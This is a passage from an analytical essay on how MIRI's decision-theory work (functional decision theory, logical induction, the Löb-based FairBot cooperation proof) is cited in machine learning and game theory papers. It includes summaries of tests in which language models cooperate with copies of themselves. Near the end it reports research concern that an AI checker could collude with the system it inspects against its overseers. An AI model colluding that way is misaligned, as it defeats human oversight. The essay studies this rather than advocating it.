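Steinhardt then thought that if a few MIRI researchers had worked on verification (proving mathematically that a neural network will behave within set limits) and made little impression on academics, their papers would reliably qualify. Yet Riedel and Deibel had at first left out an early verification paper by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter that many people were building on. Riedel added it when Steinhardt first complained, but guessed that he would drop it at the next review because its motivation was too near-term. Riedel said the hypothetical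 MIRI papers should not qualify either, but conceded that MIRI would probably explain the link to transformative AI, making it easier for him to see.

The objection does not affect any individual paper's citation count, but it does affect rankings, because a MIRI paper can rank high on a list that omits its most cited competitors. The database also cannot be used to compare MIRI with the rest of machine learning, which the compilers did not try to cover.

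The database describes the field as of 2020, and nothing appears to have directly replaced it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review has newer counts, but it does not rank organisations and probably misses most papers on decision theory. Neither source gives a current total for the corpus.

### Adjusting for age and field

Older papers have had longer to collect citations, so the usual first step is to divide a paper's total by the years since its release. *Functional Decision Theory* came out in October 2017. If its count of 49 citations was made in 2026, it has received between 5.4 and 5.9 a year. *Logical Induction* came out in September 2016, and its 39 citations by April 2026 average 4.1 a year.

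The game theory papers used for comparison appear to have modest citation counts. The MaRDI portal, a database of mathematical research, lists 20 works that cite *Program equilibrium*, Tennenholtz's 2004 paper that introduced the concept. That is about 0.9 citations a year over 22 years. *Robust program equilibrium* (2019), by Caspar Oesterheld, is closer in age to *Functional Decision Theory*. The portal lists one related item for it, apparently a citation, which is about 0.1 a year.

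On these figures, *Functional Decision Theory* receives about six times as many citations a year as the paper that founded the study of program equilibrium. But the difference probably comes more from the databases than from the papers. The MaRDI portal concentrates on mathematics, so it is likely to miss many of the computer science conference papers and preprints that a general database would count. A fair comparison would take both papers' counts from the same database on the same day.

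A comparison with machine learning gives the opposite impression. *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the design behind most large language models, also dates from 2017. By 2025 it had well over 100,000 citations on Google Scholar, or more than 12,000 a year, over 2,000 times the rate for *Functional Decision Theory*. But it is one of the most cited papers in the field, and almost any work would look negligible beside it. A less famous paper would also be an unreliable benchmark, since the two 2019 papers with Hendrycks as first author differed in citations by a factor of four.

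Work from the same circle offers a fairer comparison. The Goodhart's law paper that David Manheim cited as a success for the preprint route appeared in 2018 and had about 57 citations by around 2022, roughly 13 a year. That is more than twice the rate for *Functional Decision Theory*, if the two counts are comparable. But the Goodhart paper concerned a problem that people in many fields meet when they set targets.

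Bibliometricians, who study publications statistically, divide a paper's citation count by the average for papers of the same field and year, rather than comparing it with a single paper. A score of 1 means that the paper has an average number of citations. The result depends on the field, and *Logical Induction* is listed under artificial intelligence, logic and probability. If, purely for illustration, the average 2016 paper had 10 citations in logic and 40 in artificial intelligence, *Logical Induction*, with 39, would have nearly four times the average for logic and about the average for artificial intelligence.

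A paper's citation rate also depends on which release date is used. Riedel and Deibel dated published articles by their publication, so their database lists *Cheating Death in Damascus* as a 2020 paper, though a manuscript had been available since 2017. As of October 2026, its citation rate is about 50% higher when measured from journal publication than from the manuscript's appearance. The choice changes the rate for *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* by only about 5%, because MIRI announced that paper in December 2014 (*New report*), seven months before it reached arXiv.

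Adjusting for age and subject could show whether the corpus gets unusually many or few citations if the counts came from one database on a single date and could be compared with those of a large group of similar papers. The recorded counts do not meet those conditions. They show only that *Functional Decision Theory* and *Logical Induction* each had roughly a few dozen citations in whichever database someone consulted. One person could read all the citing papers in a matter of days.

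## Which machine learning papers cite this work, and for what?

*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), an analysis of Newcomb's problem, lists *Functional Decision Theory* in its bibliography next to standard works of philosophy. The entry alone doesn't show what the citation is for, which a reader can learn only by finding where it occurs in the text.

Six papers from 2015 to 2026 allow such a check. All apply methods from AI research to Newcomb-like problems, in which the outcome depends on a prediction or a copy of the agent's choice. They are a convenience sample, chosen because their titles or subjects suggested a connection with the corpus, so they probably cite it much more often than machine learning papers in general do.

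### Newcomb's problem without the corpus

Two machine learning papers connect Newcomb's problem to self-driving cars. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) applies reinforcement learning to Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, treating them as examples of the dilemmas that autonomous agents face when they deal with people. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, NeurIPS 2021) begins with a driving example. If other drivers learn that a type of car never takes risks, they may cut it off more often, so the car's journey times depend on its reputation as well as on how it drives that day.

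In a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, rewards depend only on the state of the world and the action taken. Bell and colleagues also let rewards depend on the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the agent takes only the opaque box with probability p, and the predictor knows p. One-boxing gives a reward of 10 with probability p and otherwise nothing, an average of 10p. Two-boxing always gives 5 more.

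Two-boxing therefore looks better by 5 at any fixed p. But the policy's average reward is p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p, which rises from 5 for an agent that always takes both boxes to 10 for one that always takes one.

The paper is about value-based learners, which estimate the reward for each action, mostly take the action with the highest estimate, and correct the estimates as rewards come in. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner eventually takes only the actions with the highest estimates, and its estimates become accurate for whatever policy it settles on, then it can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy. Under a ratifiable policy, every action the learner takes is the best available given that policy. If the learner settled on a policy that included a worse action, its estimates would come to reflect the difference, and it would move away from that policy.

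In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes. Any learner whose policy converges therefore gets a payoff of 5 when it could have had 10.

Bell and colleagues also prove that a ratifiable policy exists whenever rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy, using Kakutani's 1941 fixed-point theorem. The learner may still never reach such a policy. Death in Damascus, another old problem, is an example. The agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he predicts she will be. She scores 10 if she avoids him and 0 if she doesn't. If she stays with probability d, staying is worth 10(1 − d) and fleeing is worth 10d, so only an even split is ratifiable. A learner that nearly always takes its top-rated action never splits evenly, so its policy never settles.

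Softmax learners, which spread probability over actions according to their estimates, can do better. In an asymmetric version of the problem, the learner reliably found the best policy, fleeing two times in three, if its randomness decreased slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action problem in which a softmax learner almost surely never settles, because its updates push it away from the only ratifiable policy.

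The paper's 32 references include no MIRI report, forum post or paper from the FDT family. The paper cites Nozick for Newcomb's problem, the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper for Death in Damascus, and an encyclopedia article on causal decision theory for ratifiability. The closest reference is *A theory of bounded inductive rationality*, co-written by Abram Demski, who also co-wrote *Embedded Agency*. It is cited only in a list of results about learning in games.

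The omission is informative because the paper has an obvious place for a citation. Bell and colleagues suggest that future learners might avoid the failures they describe by predicting reward as a function of the whole policy. Choosing a policy by its overall consequences is close to what FDT recommends, yet they cite only machine learning research for this idea. The 2018 AI Safety Camp supported the project, so they may well have known MIRI's work, but they did not need it for their theorems.

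### A source of problems in 2015

The corpus is much more visible in an earlier paper about agents that are part of the world they act on. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) extends CDT and EDT from single choices to sequences of choices. Five of its 24 references belong to the corpus, and the work began at a workshop that MIRI sponsored.

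One of the five, a 2013 MIRI report by Alex Altair, is the source of the toxoplasmosis problem, which Everitt and colleagues use as a test case. It involves a parasite that makes people fond of cats. Petting a kitten is pleasant and does not cause infection, but infected people are more likely to do it. CDT recommends petting the kitten, and EDT recommends against it because petting is evidence of having the parasite. Everitt and colleagues say that philosophers already knew the problem as the smoking lesion, but they prefer the kitten version because it is now well known that smoking causes cancer.

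They then add an earlier step, in which the agent can pay a doctor to find and remove the parasite. An evidential agent can treat either its next action or its entire future policy as evidence, and here the two versions choose differently. The agent that considers its whole policy notes that it would refuse to pet a kitten, takes this as a sign that it is healthy and skips the doctor. The agent that considers only its next action pays the doctor. Everitt and colleagues prove that the two causal versions are equivalent, because an intervention gives a causal agent no evidence about the hidden state.

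The other four corpus works have smaller roles. The FairBot paper is cited as an example of programs that cooperate without prior coordination, but under its workshop title, *Program equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma via Löb's theorem*, so a search for only *Robust Cooperation* would miss it. Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* is cited for an open question about how to model an agent's uncertainty, and another of their papers is cited for the case of an agent playing against its own source code.

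Everitt and colleagues mention timeless and updateless decision theory at the end of their paper as attempts to model agents that know they are part of the world, and report that both have so far "eluded explicit formalization". No definition or proof in the paper depends on either theory. The paper cites this work mainly as a source of problems.

### Functional decision theory as a causal graph

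Tom Everitt, by then at Google DeepMind, returned to the missing formalisation eight years later. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) expresses EDT, CDT and FDT in one notation. In a causal graph, each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from each variable to those it directly affects. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to x from outside and removes the arrows leading into X, so the new value carries no information about X's usual causes.

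A *mechanised* graph gives every variable a second node, which determines how the variable responds to its inputs. For the agent's decision D, MacDermott and colleagues call this node the decision rule, R. In Newcomb's problem, R affects the outcome both by determining D and by determining the prediction, and hence whether the opaque box is full.

The three theories differ in what they do to this graph, where U is utility:

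- EDT calculates E[U | D = d], given what the agent has observed. Learning D reveals something about R, and therefore about the prediction, so EDT takes one box.
- CDT calculates E[U | do(D = d)], also given the observations. Setting D by intervention cuts its link to R, so the prediction stays as it was and CDT takes both boxes.
- FDT calculates E[U | do(R = r)], with no observations in the formula. Setting R changes the decision and the prediction together, so FDT takes one box.

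Leaving out the observations matters in a variant where both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if she expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. An agent who sees the million gains $1,000 by taking both boxes, as CDT and EDT recommend. But if the predictor is 99% accurate, an agent who follows that recommendation usually finds the second box empty and averages $11,000, the same as a two-boxer in the original problem. An agent whose rule is to leave the $1,000 when she sees the million averages 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. FDT compares rules before anyone looks in the boxes, so it recommends leaving the $1,000. MacDermott and colleagues call this feature updatelessness and cite Dai's 2009 post for it, alongside similar proposals from philosophers.

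FDT also requires an unusual notion of causation. A prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one program shows why. In a physical model, changing the compiled version of one copy doesn't affect the other. In what MacDermott and colleagues call a logical-causal model, the intervention changes how the source code compiles everywhere, so the other copy's policy changes too. An agent whose theory sets R but uses the physical model takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem but defects against its copy.

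Combining the two distinctions gives six theories:

| Theory | What it calculates | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | E[U \| D, observations] | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | E[U \| do(D), observations] | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | As CDT, in a logical-causal model | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | E[U \| R] | One box | One box | Cooperate |
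| Updateless CDT | E[U \| do(R)] | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | As updateless CDT, in a logical-causal model | One box | One box | Cooperate |

MacDermott and colleagues believe that the third of these, updateful FDT, is new to the literature. It should differ from EDT in the termite letter case, which they call XOR Blackmail. They cite two corpus papers for that case. They also simplify FDT by having the agent choose the whole rule, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares have it choose the output of the decision function for the current observation.

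The paper engages with this work in substance, since FDT is one of the three theories it sets out to characterise. Five of its 33 references belong to the corpus, and two of those are LessWrong posts. The second post, a 2021 exchange between MIRI and the funder Open Philanthropy, contains an informal classification by Scott Garrabrant with three distinctions and eight possible positions. MacDermott and colleagues describe their classification as essentially a simplified version of his. The post therefore shaped the central table of the paper, which came from Imperial College London and Google DeepMind.

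The same paper gives engineers a reason not to use FDT. In principle, a researcher can learn what EDT needs by observing similar agents, and what CDT needs by running a randomised trial that assigns actions to them. Nobody knows how to learn from observation or experiment what would happen under a logical intervention. MacDermott and colleagues call this an epistemic problem and consider updateless EDT "probably an adequate substitute" for FDT, including for analysing the incentives of machine learning systems. In their view, the two theories seem to disagree only on problems that philosophers suspect are poorly defined. The paper therefore makes serious use of FDT but also criticises it, and a reader who followed its advice would adopt updatelessness from the corpus but not logical causation.

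### An evolutionary contest

Topper (2020), at the University of Central Florida, accepts FDT in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* and tests it in simulated populations. The agents play several games and reproduce in proportion to their scores. *Functional Decision Theory* is the only corpus work among the paper's 12 references, and the rest of the paper depends on it.

In one game, each agent guesses a number from 0 to 100 and tries to hit two-thirds of the average guess. The population starts with equal numbers of three types. Random agents guess 50 on average. An FDT agent assumes that all other FDT agents will make the same guess as it does. A CDT agent treats the guesses of other CDT agents as independent of its own and leaves them out of its calculation. If C and F are the two types' guesses, then

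C = ⅔ × (½ × 50 + ½ × F)

F = ⅔ × (⅓ × 50 + ⅓ × C + ⅓ × F)

and the solution is C = 23.68 and F = 21.05. The average of all guesses is 31.58, and two-thirds of that is 21.05, so the FDT agents are exactly right. In the long run the population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT, even when CDT started with 80%.

The result is weaker than it looks, because FDT's advantage comes from a restriction that Topper put on the CDT agents. CDT allows an agent to predict what others of its type will do, and here that would have been easy. Topper concedes that the CDT agents' behaviour is "perhaps rather shallow" and expects that a better causal model would still be imperfect. The simulation shows that someone can program an agent with FDT's assumption about its copies, but not that a competent CDT agent would lose.

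Topper runs into the same obstacle as MacDermott and colleagues. Computer scientists have methods for building causal graphs from data, but no equivalent for logical connections. Topper hopes that neural networks might one day learn to detect variables that depend on a common decision function. The difficulty doesn't arise in the simulation because the programmer tells each FDT agent which others share its reasoning.

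### Tests on language models

Newcomb-like problems have become more relevant in practice as companies deploy many copies of the same language model. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told models how similar they were to their opponent before a prisoner's dilemma. The researchers tested nine models at similarity scores from 0% to 100% in 10-point steps and sampled each decision ten times.

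Six of the models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, switching fully to cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of cases at 80%, but never at higher scores. The ninth model, the older GPT-4o, chose more or less at random at every score.

Kundu and colleagues explain the switch with a new equilibrium concept, in which a player considering a change of strategy believes that the opponent will make the same change with probability b. With the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a cooperator who switches to defection expects b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation when b is above ½. A defector who switches to cooperation expects 2b, which is more than the 1 from mutual defection under the same condition. Mutual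 cooperation is therefore the only equilibrium of this kind when b is above ½. At b = 0 the concept reduces to the ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which each player assumes that the other's strategy stays fixed.

This is close to the kind of case FDT addresses, since the models may share the program that makes the decision. But the main text mentions FDT only in a footnote: "Actions may even be logically tied together instead of correlated". Kundu and colleagues credit their reasoning to EDT, Douglas Hofstadter's idea of superrationality and the economist John Roemer's work on Kantian equilibrium. They say that their concept requires accepting some EDT-style reasoning, and that a causal decision theorist would defect whatever the score. Removing the FDT citation would change nothing in the theory or the experiments.

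The evidence probably encourages the evidential framing, because a score of 80% measures how often two systems give the same answers, which is a correlation. It does not show whether they compute the same function, as the calculators in Yudkowsky and Soares's example do. The models' written reasoning was similarly mixed. Some treated the opponent as an independent decision-maker and defected, while others read the score as the probability that the opponent would copy them.

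Some of the cooperation also had little to do with any decision theory. When Kundu and colleagues told the models that the score came from random die rolls or coin tosses, only DeepSeek and Gemma treated it as noise, and they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%.

The paper also uses Newcomb-like questions as one of its ten sources for a similarity score. The questions come from *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (2024) and measure which decision theory a model leans towards. When the score was the rate at which two models agreed on these questions, the average payoff in the dilemma was 1.43, compared with 1.73 for questions on moral choices and 1.02 for a difficult knowledge exam.

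Here too, researchers describe the models mainly in terms of EDT and CDT. Kundu and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models had attitudes more favourable to EDT, a trend they trace to earlier work by Oesterheld and others. Philosophers had established the contrast between EDT and CDT before MIRI took up the subject, so more experiments of this kind can appear without adding many citations to the corpus.

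### Forum posts as sources

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper, makes the heaviest use of forum posts in the sample. Five of its 14 references are posts on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where Vanessa Kosoy and others developed infra-Bayesianism, the theory on which Aryal and colleagues based their agent. They call infra-Bayesianism a "decision-theoretic framework", so the posts belong in the corpus, although they are not part of the FDT family.

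An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis about its environment and maximises the average result. An infra-Bayesian agent can also hold a set of hypotheses without assigning probabilities within the set, and it chooses the policy with the best worst case. If it knows only that one slot machine pays out between 30% and 70% of the time and another between 40% and 80%, it picks the second, because the lowest possible payout rate is 40% rather than 30%.

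The update rule is relevant to Newcomb-like problems. When an observation rules out a possible course of events, a Bayesian agent drops that possibility from its calculation. The infra-Bayesian agent keeps the value it would have received there as a fixed term, so its choices stay consistent with the plan it would have made beforehand. Dai's agent in the coin-toss case has a similar aim when she pays $100 after the coin lands heads.

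Aryal and colleagues tested the agent on a Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and a possible $10 in the opaque one. If the agent takes one box with probability p, a predictor of accuracy α predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). Per unit increase in p, the expected content of the opaque box rises by $10(2α − 1) and the agent loses $1 from the transparent box. One-boxing is therefore better when α exceeds 0.55, and the agent switched at that point. But they had given the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

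The infra-Bayesian agent was also safer in a test where the higher-reward arm of two could inflict a loss of 1,000. It hit this trap in 4% of runs, while a Bayesian agent whose prior wrongly treated such traps as rare hit it in 65%. When traps really were rare, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median regret (the reward lost relative to the best policy) of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a well-informed Bayesian agent.

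Aryal and colleagues argue that CDT and EDT both misrepresent the causal structure of Newcomb's problem, and that their agent takes one box for the right reason. Yudkowsky and Soares make much the same claim for FDT, but Aryal and colleagues cite neither them nor Dai. They cite Bell and colleagues on Newcomb-like problems in reinforcement learning. So work from LessWrong has reached this paper, but not the part that most people associate with MIRI's decision theory.

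The five posts appear in a formal bibliography with authors, titles, dates and web addresses, so citation software has entries to parse. Matching could still fail because one entry credits a username, Diffractor, and two have "LessWrong" attached to the end of the title.

The other paper that cites forum posts, by MacDermott and colleagues, is a preprint. The sample includes only one paper from the main programme of a large machine learning conference, by Bell and colleagues, and it cites no forum posts. The sample therefore contains no paper from NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the three leading machine learning conferences, that cites a forum post about decision theory. A single main-programme paper is very little evidence of how common the practice is.

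### What a survey of the conferences covers

A 2026 survey of AI safety research at those three conferences comes closest to a systematic check. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 through ICLR and ICML 2026, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classed 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety papers and sorted these into 17 subjects. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, had 657 papers. Agent foundations, the subject that would include most of the corpus, had 27, or about one in 2,000 accepted papers.

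The compilers then searched the full text of the safety papers for a list of organisations and funders, and a language model checked each match. About 600 papers had a confirmed tie to at least one of them. MATS, a fellowship programme for safety researchers, led the most papers with 48, followed by the Montreal research institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. The written results give no figure for MIRI. If the compilers tracked it, it led at most 42 papers, and probably far fewer, since only 27 papers were in agent foundations.

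These figures measure who publishes on safety, and a paper can cite MIRI without having any tie to it. The compilers leave analysing citation networks to future work, and suggest checking whether papers from safety organisations cite independent ones. The survey would also miss much of the relevant work. It classifies papers by their abstracts, so it could easily place the paper by Bell and colleagues outside safety, since that abstract never mentions the subject. It also excludes workshop papers and preprints, which rules out the papers by Aryal and colleagues, MacDermott and colleagues, and Topper. Still, reading the bibliographies of the 27 agent foundations papers would take only a few days and would give a first citation count for the conferences.

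The table lists the six papers by type of venue. The sample is small and not random, so its proportions do not generalize to machine learning as a whole.

| Venue type | Paper | Corpus works cited | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main conference (NeurIPS) | Bell and colleagues, 2021 | None of 32 references | None |
| Workshop (Reinforcement Learning Conference) | Aryal and colleagues, 2026 | Five forum posts of 14 references, none on the FDT family | Result built on |
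| Other academic publication (Springer) | Everitt and colleagues, 2015 | Five of 24 references, including *Timeless Decision Theory* and the FairBot workshop paper | Source of a problem |
| Preprint | Topper, 2020 | One of 12 references, *Functional Decision Theory* | Result built on |
| Preprint | MacDermott and colleagues, 2023 | Five of 33 references, including two LessWrong posts | Result built on, and target of criticism |
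| Preprint | Kundu and colleagues, 2026 | *Functional Decision Theory*, in a footnote | Passing mention |

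## Which game theory and cooperative AI papers cite it, and for what?

Of the six machine learning papers, only the one by Everitt and colleagues cites the FairBot paper, and only as an example. Papers about programs that read each other's code cite it far more often. Most of these are in game theory or cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems with different goals can reach outcomes that suit all of them. Of the results in the corpus, they are most likely to mention the proof that two FairBots cooperate.

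### Cooperation by proof, step by step

Barasz and colleagues prove the result first for two copies of one program, then for two FairBots written separately, which shows that the programs need not share any code. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. As before, □A means that A is provable in Peano arithmetic.

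1. Each FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does, so □B → A and □A → B.
2. If A and B both have proofs, then A and B are therefore both true.
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. Peano arithmetic can carry out steps 1 to 4 itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B". Both programs find the proof they need and cooperate.

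The last step, which seems to produce a proof from nothing, works because of a sentence that refers to itself. Let P be "A and B", and let S be the sentence "if S has a proof, then P is true". Suppose S has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so Peano arithmetic can also prove that S has a proof. Combining this with S gives a proof of P. By step 4, P is true if it has a proof. So if S has a proof, P is true, which is the statement S. This reasoning is a proof of S, so P follows.

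Vladimir Slepnev first proved the result in an unpublished draft, and Barasz and colleagues reproduce his proof with his permission. FairBots still cooperate when translated into another programming language. Two FairBots can cooperate even if they search for proofs in formal systems that contradict each other, as long as a shared weaker system supports the argument.

PrudentBot must also prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects. If the opponent is FairBot, this means proving that FairBot will find no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Peano arithmetic cannot prove this, because an inconsistent system would contain a proof of anything and Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore runs this check in Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

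### Programs that stop searching

Nobody could run these programs as defined, because they search through infinitely many proofs. Barasz and colleagues said that versions with a limit on proof length would also work, and that logicians already knew bounded forms of Löb's theorem. Critch worked out a bounded form of the theorem for this purpose in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*.

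Critch's FairBot searches for a proof, shorter than k characters, that its opponent will cooperate, and defects if it finds none. Two copies cooperate with each other if k is large enough, though they might seem bound to defect because each needs a proof that the other will cooperate. Critch says he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two copies would do, and all of them got it wrong at first, as he had.

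His theorem concerns a statement p(k) that depends on a number k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". Suppose a formal system can prove, for all k at once, that p(k) is true if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters. If f grows fast enough, the system can also prove p(k) for every k above some threshold. Two FairBots cooperate if their limit is large enough, though they defect if it is very small.

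Critch extends this to a class of programs. Roughly, he calls a program fair if a proof that its opponent cooperates is enough to make it cooperate, with an allowance for longer proofs when the opponent's code is longer. Any two fair programs cooperate if both search far enough for proofs, even if they have different authors and different code.

Critch did this work at MIRI, so his paper also belongs to the corpus, although it is not one of the seven main works. It came out in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019 under a new title, which begins *A parametric, resource-bounded generalization of Löb's theorem*. Later authors cite it under both titles, so a search for only one will miss some citations.

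### Papers that build on the proofs

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, apply the idea to human organisations as well as software, since a company can read another company's bylaws much as a program can read another program's code. They show that some designs cooperate with each other even though they look certain to defect, and they list ten open problems. They argue that game theory is poorly equipped for such cases, because even the outcome of a single game can be hard to work out.

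One of those open problems was to determine what happens when DupocBot plays CupodBot and both have the same proof-search limit. DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, so it is the same program as Critch's bounded FairBot. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. By the same Löb argument with cooperation and defection swapped, two CupodBots defect against each other.

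Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) answer it with a symmetry argument in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Their proof system treats the two actions alike, so swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns DupocBot's code into CupodBot's and vice versa, so the two programs must take opposite actions when they play each other.

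DupocBot cannot be the only one that cooperates, because it would need a proof that CupodBot cooperates too, and the system proves only true statements. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit on proof length. This argument uses little of the theory around Löb's theorem, which suggests that at least one of the ten problems needed a new approach more than a new branch of game theory.

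A harder form of the problem that led to PrudentBot's use of a stronger system arises in this paper. A program whose proof search is limited to k characters may need to prove that another program's search, with the same limit, will fail, and that proof could itself be longer than k. Whether it fits within the limit is connected to an unsolved problem about the length of consistency proofs, so for some pairs of programs Duclaux and colleagues work out the consequences of both possible answers.

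Duclaux and colleagues wrote the theory in about 159,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of those lines. The closest earlier work they name is a 2026 Lean library by A. M. Berns, which formalises the programs of Barasz and colleagues without limits on proof length. A library like that uses the corpus heavily but may never appear in a citation count.

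Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which the more successful of eight programs spread. Every population they sampled ended in full cooperation under one answer to the unsolved problem, and about 96% did under the other. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players chose DupocBot with probability at least one in nine.

They then gave the programs incomplete information about each other. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removed. Each program cooperated only if it was confident enough that it faced a suitable opponent. When the required confidence was 80%, one set of signals led only to mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47 but allowed full cooperation at 0.48. When programs required certainty, they could cooperate only at full transparency.

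Duclaux and colleagues worry about the cooperation between programs that Barasz and colleagues wanted to achieve. In Duclaux and colleagues' main application, AI systems check one another's work, and a checker that cooperates with the system it inspects is colluding against the people in charge. The FairBot result can therefore influence safety research even if the researchers don't share MIRI's hopes for it.

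Three of the paper's 45 references belong to the corpus: the FairBot paper, Critch's 2019 article and a 2013 LessWrong post by Alex Mennen. Mennen reported the results of a tournament between programs that could see each other's source code, and Duclaux and colleagues copied some of their test programs from it. The paper cites no work from the FDT family.

They credit DupocBot to Critch and colleagues, whose 2022 paper came out of the University of California, Berkeley, and is not part of the corpus. The same rule is in Critch's 2016 paper, so a later work gets some of the credit for a MIRI result. Citation counts for the corpus miss such credit unless the authors also cite the original, as they do here.

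### Simulation instead of proof

A program can also predict its opponent by running the opponent's code. Barasz and colleagues set this approach aside because two such programs would simulate each other forever. Caspar Oesterheld solved this problem in *Robust program equilibrium*, in the journal *Theory and Decision*. His program cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent's code, with itself as the opponent, and copies the resulting move.

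If two copies meet, the first simulates the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. At every level there is a chance ε that the chain stops with cooperation, so it lasts about 1/ε levels on average. Each level then copies the cooperation of the level below it, up to the top. A rival that always defects gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 2ε. This is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation if ε is below ½.

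This program resembles tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. Oesterheld shows how to turn other repeated-game strategies into programs for a game played once, and proves that the programs inherit properties of the strategies.

The MaRDI portal's list of works cited in *Robust program equilibrium* includes Critch's article on Löb's theorem and earlier work by Tennenholtz and Howard. It also has two entries marked only "Unnamed Item". Either could be the FairBot paper, in which case a citation count based on this list would miss it.

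Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* cites the FairBot paper and depends on it. It shows that his program and a proof-searching FairBot cooperate with each other and form an equilibrium. His program either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's move, so it is certain to cooperate if FairBot does. A proof that FairBot cooperates would therefore yield a proof that its opponent cooperates, which would make FairBot cooperate. This again gives □P → P, where P is the statement that FairBot cooperates, so by Löb's theorem both programs cooperate.

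The compatibility result matters because players who want to cooperate might choose different kinds of program. Without it, a player would have to guess which kind the others had chosen.

Two later papers extend Oesterheld's program rather than FairBot. In *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure*, Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton study players with private information, using programs that reveal it only under certain conditions. They say theirs is the first study of program equilibrium with private information.

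The other paper, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) by Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, studies games with more than two players, where Oesterheld's original design has problems. That design also doesn't give a full folk theorem, meaning a proof that programs can sustain every outcome that gives each player at least as much as she could secure alone. Cooper and colleagues prove one for programs with access to the same random numbers, but without shared randomness their programs can sustain only some of these outcomes.

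Researchers in this second line of work can make progress without using Löb's theorem. The topic list for AXRP's podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) puts proof-based approaches under "prior work". The interview also covers whether the two kinds of program are compatible, so the older result remains relevant because new programs should be able to cooperate with proof-based ones.

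### Language models that read each other's code

The theory assumed programs that can understand any other program, and until recently no practical ones existed. Large language models can read and write code, and two papers from 2025 use them as players.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, the paper with the appendix on FairBot, was written at universities in China and Canada and cites Barasz and colleagues. It lists their preprint and workshop version as separate entries, so a careless count would record one work as two. It also cites Critch's 2016 preprint, but nothing from the FDT family.

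The paper uses a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, to read an opponent's strategy as source code, write a program in reply, and revise it in response to errors and scores. It tests this method on three small coordination games and a game in which two agents gather food on a grid. The agents found the best outcome almost at once in the coordination games, but their results in the food game were unstable.

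The coordination games give both players the same payoff, and collecting food always takes two agents and rewards both. Neither player can gain by betraying the other, so the experiments don't include the problem that FairBot solves. The paper presents the language model as a looser substitute for formal proof, which it calls impractical for arbitrary programs. The FairBot material explains why reading code could matter, but the method would work the same way without that material.

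They also overstate the result, writing that the Löb argument "effectively establishes" a folk theorem for games between programs. FairBot sustains one outcome, mutual cooperation, and Barasz and colleagues credit the folk theorems in this field to other researchers, including Lance Fortnow.

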